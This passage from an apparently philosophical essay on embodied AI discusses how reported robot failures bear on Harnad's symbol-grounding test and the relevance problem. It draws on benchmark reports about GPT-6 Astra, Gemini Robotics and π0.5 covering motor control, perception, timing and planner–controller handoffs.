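| Lost track of change | It looks for the spoon in the cupboard | It opens and closes the same drawer repeatedly |

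Many failures seem to be in motor control. The best evidence is that models do much worse when a task requires similar knowledge but more precision. *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 机器之心, reports that GPT-6 Astra put a red block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20. According to Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*, the July 2026 version of Gemini Robotics succeeded 92% of the time at unscrewing a light bulb but only 36% of the time at screwing one in.

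Perception is harder to separate from motor control, because a robot that misjudges the slot's position by a few millimetres will also miss it. Perception problems are clearest when the robot can't see what it needs. Physical Intelligence reported that π0.5's arm sometimes blocked its view of a spill. XDOF's tests include finding a marker pen behind other objects, where the robot has to move something to look.

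Another of XDOF's tasks closely resembles Dennett's story. A soft toy lies out of reach on a towel, and the robot has to pull the towel to bring the toy closer. The solution depends on the inference that Dennett's first robot missed, that pulling an object also moves what is on it. 量子位 lists this among the tasks on which GPT-6.2 Astra improved. However, moving the toy is the robot's goal here, and an effect is easier to overlook when it is unrelated to the goal.

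In the humanoid test, no model displaced a package while walking to its destination. This counts against the idea that such robots generally ignore side effects, although hitting things is an obvious risk of walking. Engineers can also guard against collisions directly, as with a mechanism in Gemini Robotics 2.5 that adjusts the robot's movements near hazards. 智东西 reports that this increased safe completion of tasks by 33% near obstacles and by 43% near people. As in classical AI, the designers chose which side effect to guard against, so the mechanism would not help a robot realise that the cup it is moving was keeping a door open.

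Physical Intelligence also reported that π0.5 repeatedly opened and closed a drawer. This looks most like a failure to keep track of change. The robot could see whether the drawer was open but apparently didn't connect this with what it had already put away. Watering several plants similarly requires a robot to keep track of what it has done, since a watered pot may look the same as an unwatered one. But a robot can also fail at this task by spilling water, so a low score wouldn't show that it had lost track.

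Researchers could separate these causes better by testing what the model represents as well as what the robot does. After the robot moves the cup, they could ask the model where the spoon is. If the model answers correctly but the robot then drops the spoon, the grip is at fault. If the model directs the hand to the cupboard, it has the wrong location for the spoon.

### How much of Harnad's test they pass

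No robot is close to passing Harnad's T3, which requires matching a person in both words and actions, but today's robots can do parts of what he asked for. Apollo 2 can identify metal brackets, much as Harnad wanted a system to identify horses, and it can also act on the brackets. If grounding comes in degrees, its internal state representing a bracket is better grounded than a text-only model's word for one.

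A general-purpose model can describe far more physical tasks than it can perform with a body. GPT-6.2 Astra can explain how to load a washing machine, yet it can't put a sock into one. Harnad would count this against the model. But poor hand control alone is a bad reason to say that "sock" means nothing to it, since a person with an injured hand may fail at the same task without anyone concluding that they no longer understand the word.

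Knowing what the robot is trying to do when it fails would be more informative. If it reaches for the sock, drops it and tries again, its word "sock" seems connected to socks even though the task is unfinished, but if it reaches for a cushion, the connection may be faulty. Even complete success would not answer Harnad's question about feeling.

### Whether grounding reaches words learned from text

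A robot may handle cups and sponges every day but never touch a glacier, and it cannot handle something abstract like a contract's validity. If handling cups grounds the word "cup", does it also help ground the thousands of words the model learned from text alone?

Harnad's example of "zebra", which inherits its grounding from "horse" and "stripes", suggests how words learned from the web could guide a robot. RT-2 did something similar when it picked up a rock as an improvised hammer. It had to connect a description of the object's purpose with something in front of the camera, then move its hand there using a movement it had learned from robot data.

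This shows that knowledge passes from text to action, but not that grounding passes from action back to text. The robot training might have improved only the final step of turning "rock" into a movement, and left the rest of the model's vocabulary unchanged. One test would be to teach a robot a new skill by practice, such as judging by touch whether a bag is nearly full, and see whether its written answers about bags also improve. If changing the internal state that guides the robot's hand also changed those answers, that would be good evidence that the model uses the same state for words and actions.

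SayCan leaves the language model's weights unchanged, so handling a thousand sponges would not change how the model processes the word "sponge". We could still say that the whole system connects the word to sponges. In a vision-language-action model, robot training adjusts the weights that process language, so it could change how the model processes words. Coelho Mollo and Millière singled out such models for this reason.

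In late 2026, general-purpose models lead Playground's ranking, and 机器之心 reports that GPT-6 Astra controlled robot arms without special robot training. This is awkward for Coelho Mollo and Millière's view, because if grounding depends on a history of selection for successful action, the best robot controllers may be less grounded in that respect than weaker ones trained for the job. The models in the humanoid test keep notes from practice, but their weights don't change. Coelho Mollo and Millière could answer that grounding and skill are different, and that general-purpose models may have acquired reference in other ways, such as training on facts. On Harnad's view, present ability counts for more than training history, so a model that can pick up the right object has that part of grounding however it learned to do so.

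### Relevance in real time

A body makes the relevance problem easier in some ways. The robot doesn't have to remember where every cup is if it can look, and what it sees can alert it to relevant details, such as a spoon in a cup. A body also rules out many options. SayCan, for example, can exclude picking up a sponge that isn't there. When the robot makes a mistake, the next camera image may show it, and the robot can often try again.

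A robot's surroundings keep changing while it computes its next action. A spoon that slides off a table 75 cm high reaches the floor in about 0.4 seconds. If a robot needs a new motor command every 20 milliseconds, a language model that takes two seconds to respond misses 100 of them. GPT-6 Astra was too slow to control a four-legged robot's walking at 50 commands a second, and the robot ran for only five seconds, according to 机器之心. It did better with robot arms because it only had to output hand positions, and a faster program calculated the joint movements.

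A robot that has correctly identified what is relevant must also act at the right time. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* describes tests in which a model has to find the right moment in a task, such as when to stop pouring coffee. The model was 91.3% accurate, and its chosen moments were off by an average of 0.96 seconds. If coffee flows at 30 millilitres a second, stopping 0.96 seconds late adds about 29 millilitres to the cup.

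Engineers deal with this by using a slow model to plan and a fast one to move the robot. This saves time, but the planner has to pass on the relevant details. If its instruction is only to carry the cup to the table, it omits that the cup must stay upright because there is a spoon in it. The fast model may detect the spoon and keep the cup level anyway. But it can't detect that the tea is for someone with a milk allergy, so the planner has to retain that information and pass it on before the robot pours the milk.
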